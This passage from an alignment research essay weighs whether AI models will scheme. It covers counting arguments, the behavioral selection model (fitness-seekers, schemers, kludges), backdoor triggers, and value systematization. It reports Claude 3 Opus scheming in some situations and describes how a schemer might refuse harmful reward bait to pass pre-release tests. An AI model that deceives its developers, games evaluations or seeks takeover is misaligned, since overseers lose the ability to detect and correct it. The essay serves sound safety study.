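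That is a fair reply, but developers now train AI agents on tasks where planning for an outcome earns reward, so the agents will probably learn to reason about how to achieve outcomes. This doesn't settle whether they would use that reasoning to deceive their developers.

Another critic agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting arguments are weak, but thought AIs "as aligned as humans" would probably scheme frequently. Human scheming already does societies some harm, and they spend resources to limit it, so this critic was more interested in how intensely and how widely AIs would scheme. Belrose answered that future AIs will be much more aligned than people, because developers will have far more control over them than anyone has over other people. The critic found this plausible, but thought AIs could easily end up about as misaligned with us as we are with each other.

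Belrose's answer may be right, but it doesn't support step 4. If AIs scheme less than people do because developers control their training, then scattered values don't explain the difference. Developers also have less control over a drive that stays dormant throughout training.

Belrose and Pope give some reasons to think that training itself works against scheming. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with a long chain of if-then reasoning. This argument is weaker now than it was in early 2024, because models have since learned to reason at length in writing before they act. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. But Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only after an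 odd string of characters, so a network can learn this kind of switch, at least when the training examples include the cue.

### What training might select

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat a mixture of drives as one of several results that training could favour. They use "motivation" to model an AI's behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything resembling a motivation. This approach is close to goal reductionism, but they consider scheming a serious possibility.

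They ask which motivations lead to behaviour that helps those same motivations keep their influence after training. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. In this simple case, several very different kinds of AI could get the highest possible reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence after training, for its own sake.
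- A schemer wants something else in the long run and seeks influence in order to get it.
- A "kludge" has several narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in just the right proportions.

These AIs could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, as Mallen (2026) stresses in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. For example, a model that cheats on tests to get reward may find new ways to get it as it becomes more capable. If the model instead cheats because of a mixture of narrow motivations that suited its training, it is much less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything it has done before.

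Mallen and Shlegeris think a very fragmented mixture of drives would have trouble with new tasks. An agent that has no suitable drive for a task may still know what would be rewarded. If a more general motivation leads it to act on this knowledge, training strengthens that motivation, much as in *Physics of RL*. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motivation for each might be enough. Narrow drives also let the agent act faster, because it doesn't have to work out how each action serves a distant aim.

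Tests before release could favour schemers. For example, developers can offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, and actually give it the reward if it accepts. A model that only wants reward will accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse. Other tests might still expose the schemer, especially if it can't tell a test from a real opportunity.

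Scheming can also depend on the situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, which schemed for animal welfare in certain situations involving animals and for long-run harmlessness in certain others, but rarely schemed in general. They acknowledge that it may have cared about both all along. Still, the example shows how an AI could scheme without the same long-term goal in every situation. Such a schemer might struggle to carry out a long plan, because the value behind the plan would often be inactive, but it could do harm whenever a situation triggered that value.

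Some mixtures of values would be dangerous even without scheming in training. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, some would lead an AI to take over the world once it had the opportunity, while others would leave its behaviour much as it was in training. So even if we knew an AI's values were scattered, we would still need to know what they were.

### Could scattered drives come together?

An AI's values might be scattered at first and become more unified later. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who hates lying to friends and breaking promises might decide that both are failures to respect people, and then apply this principle to strangers too. Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad misaligned goals that would give them a reason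 to take over.

Drives could also become more coherent without merging. A commenter on a related essay expected an agent to remove the inconsistencies it cared about, so that its drives would stop getting in each other's way, but thought it wouldn't want to become a maximiser of one thing, because the change would conflict with what it already values. Similarly, a person who loves both their children and their work can plan a week in which the two don't clash, without deciding that one matters only for the sake of the other.

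Mallen admits that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, and says reflection might be the main influence on what AIs come to want. Nobody knows whether reflection would usually stop at a compromise between drives or continue towards a single principle.

Learning to do long tasks could also make an AI's drives more unified. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AIs learned to do such tasks without also coming to want things more. By "wanting" he means only that a system tends to bring about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want apples in this sense, but we might start to say that one did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. One reader of Soares's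 post predicted instead that AIs would learn to do things like writing books with foreshadowing without having general goals that they pursue across situations.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring how long a job AI agents can complete, already had relatively few tasks that the latest models at the time couldn't do. An agent on a day-long job has to keep working towards the same result even if tests fail or files are missing, so in Soares's sense, it wants that result. But the user chose the result, and finishing the job doesn't show that the agent has an aim of its own that it carries between jobs. So far, this progress is compatible with both predictions.

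It is harder to reconcile with the idea that AIs lose their aims as tasks get longer, which is one way to read the results of Hägele and colleagues. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. An agent could keep an aim while making unpredictable mistakes about how to reach it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

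Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked AIs, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as more incoherent. This may be because they do more things, which gives observers more inconsistencies to notice. Large organisations have many conflicting aims, but some still carry out plans that take decades.

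To scheme, an AI needs an aim that lasts longer than a single task. In May 2026, Mallen wrote that AIs still tended to fail in very long contexts, with errors often accumulating. He expects them to develop new motivations after release, particularly if they get better memory, keep learning and communicate more with each other. He compares this to the way culture has shaped much of what people want. If he is right, developers can't assume that a model's values will stay scattered after release because they were scattered before it.
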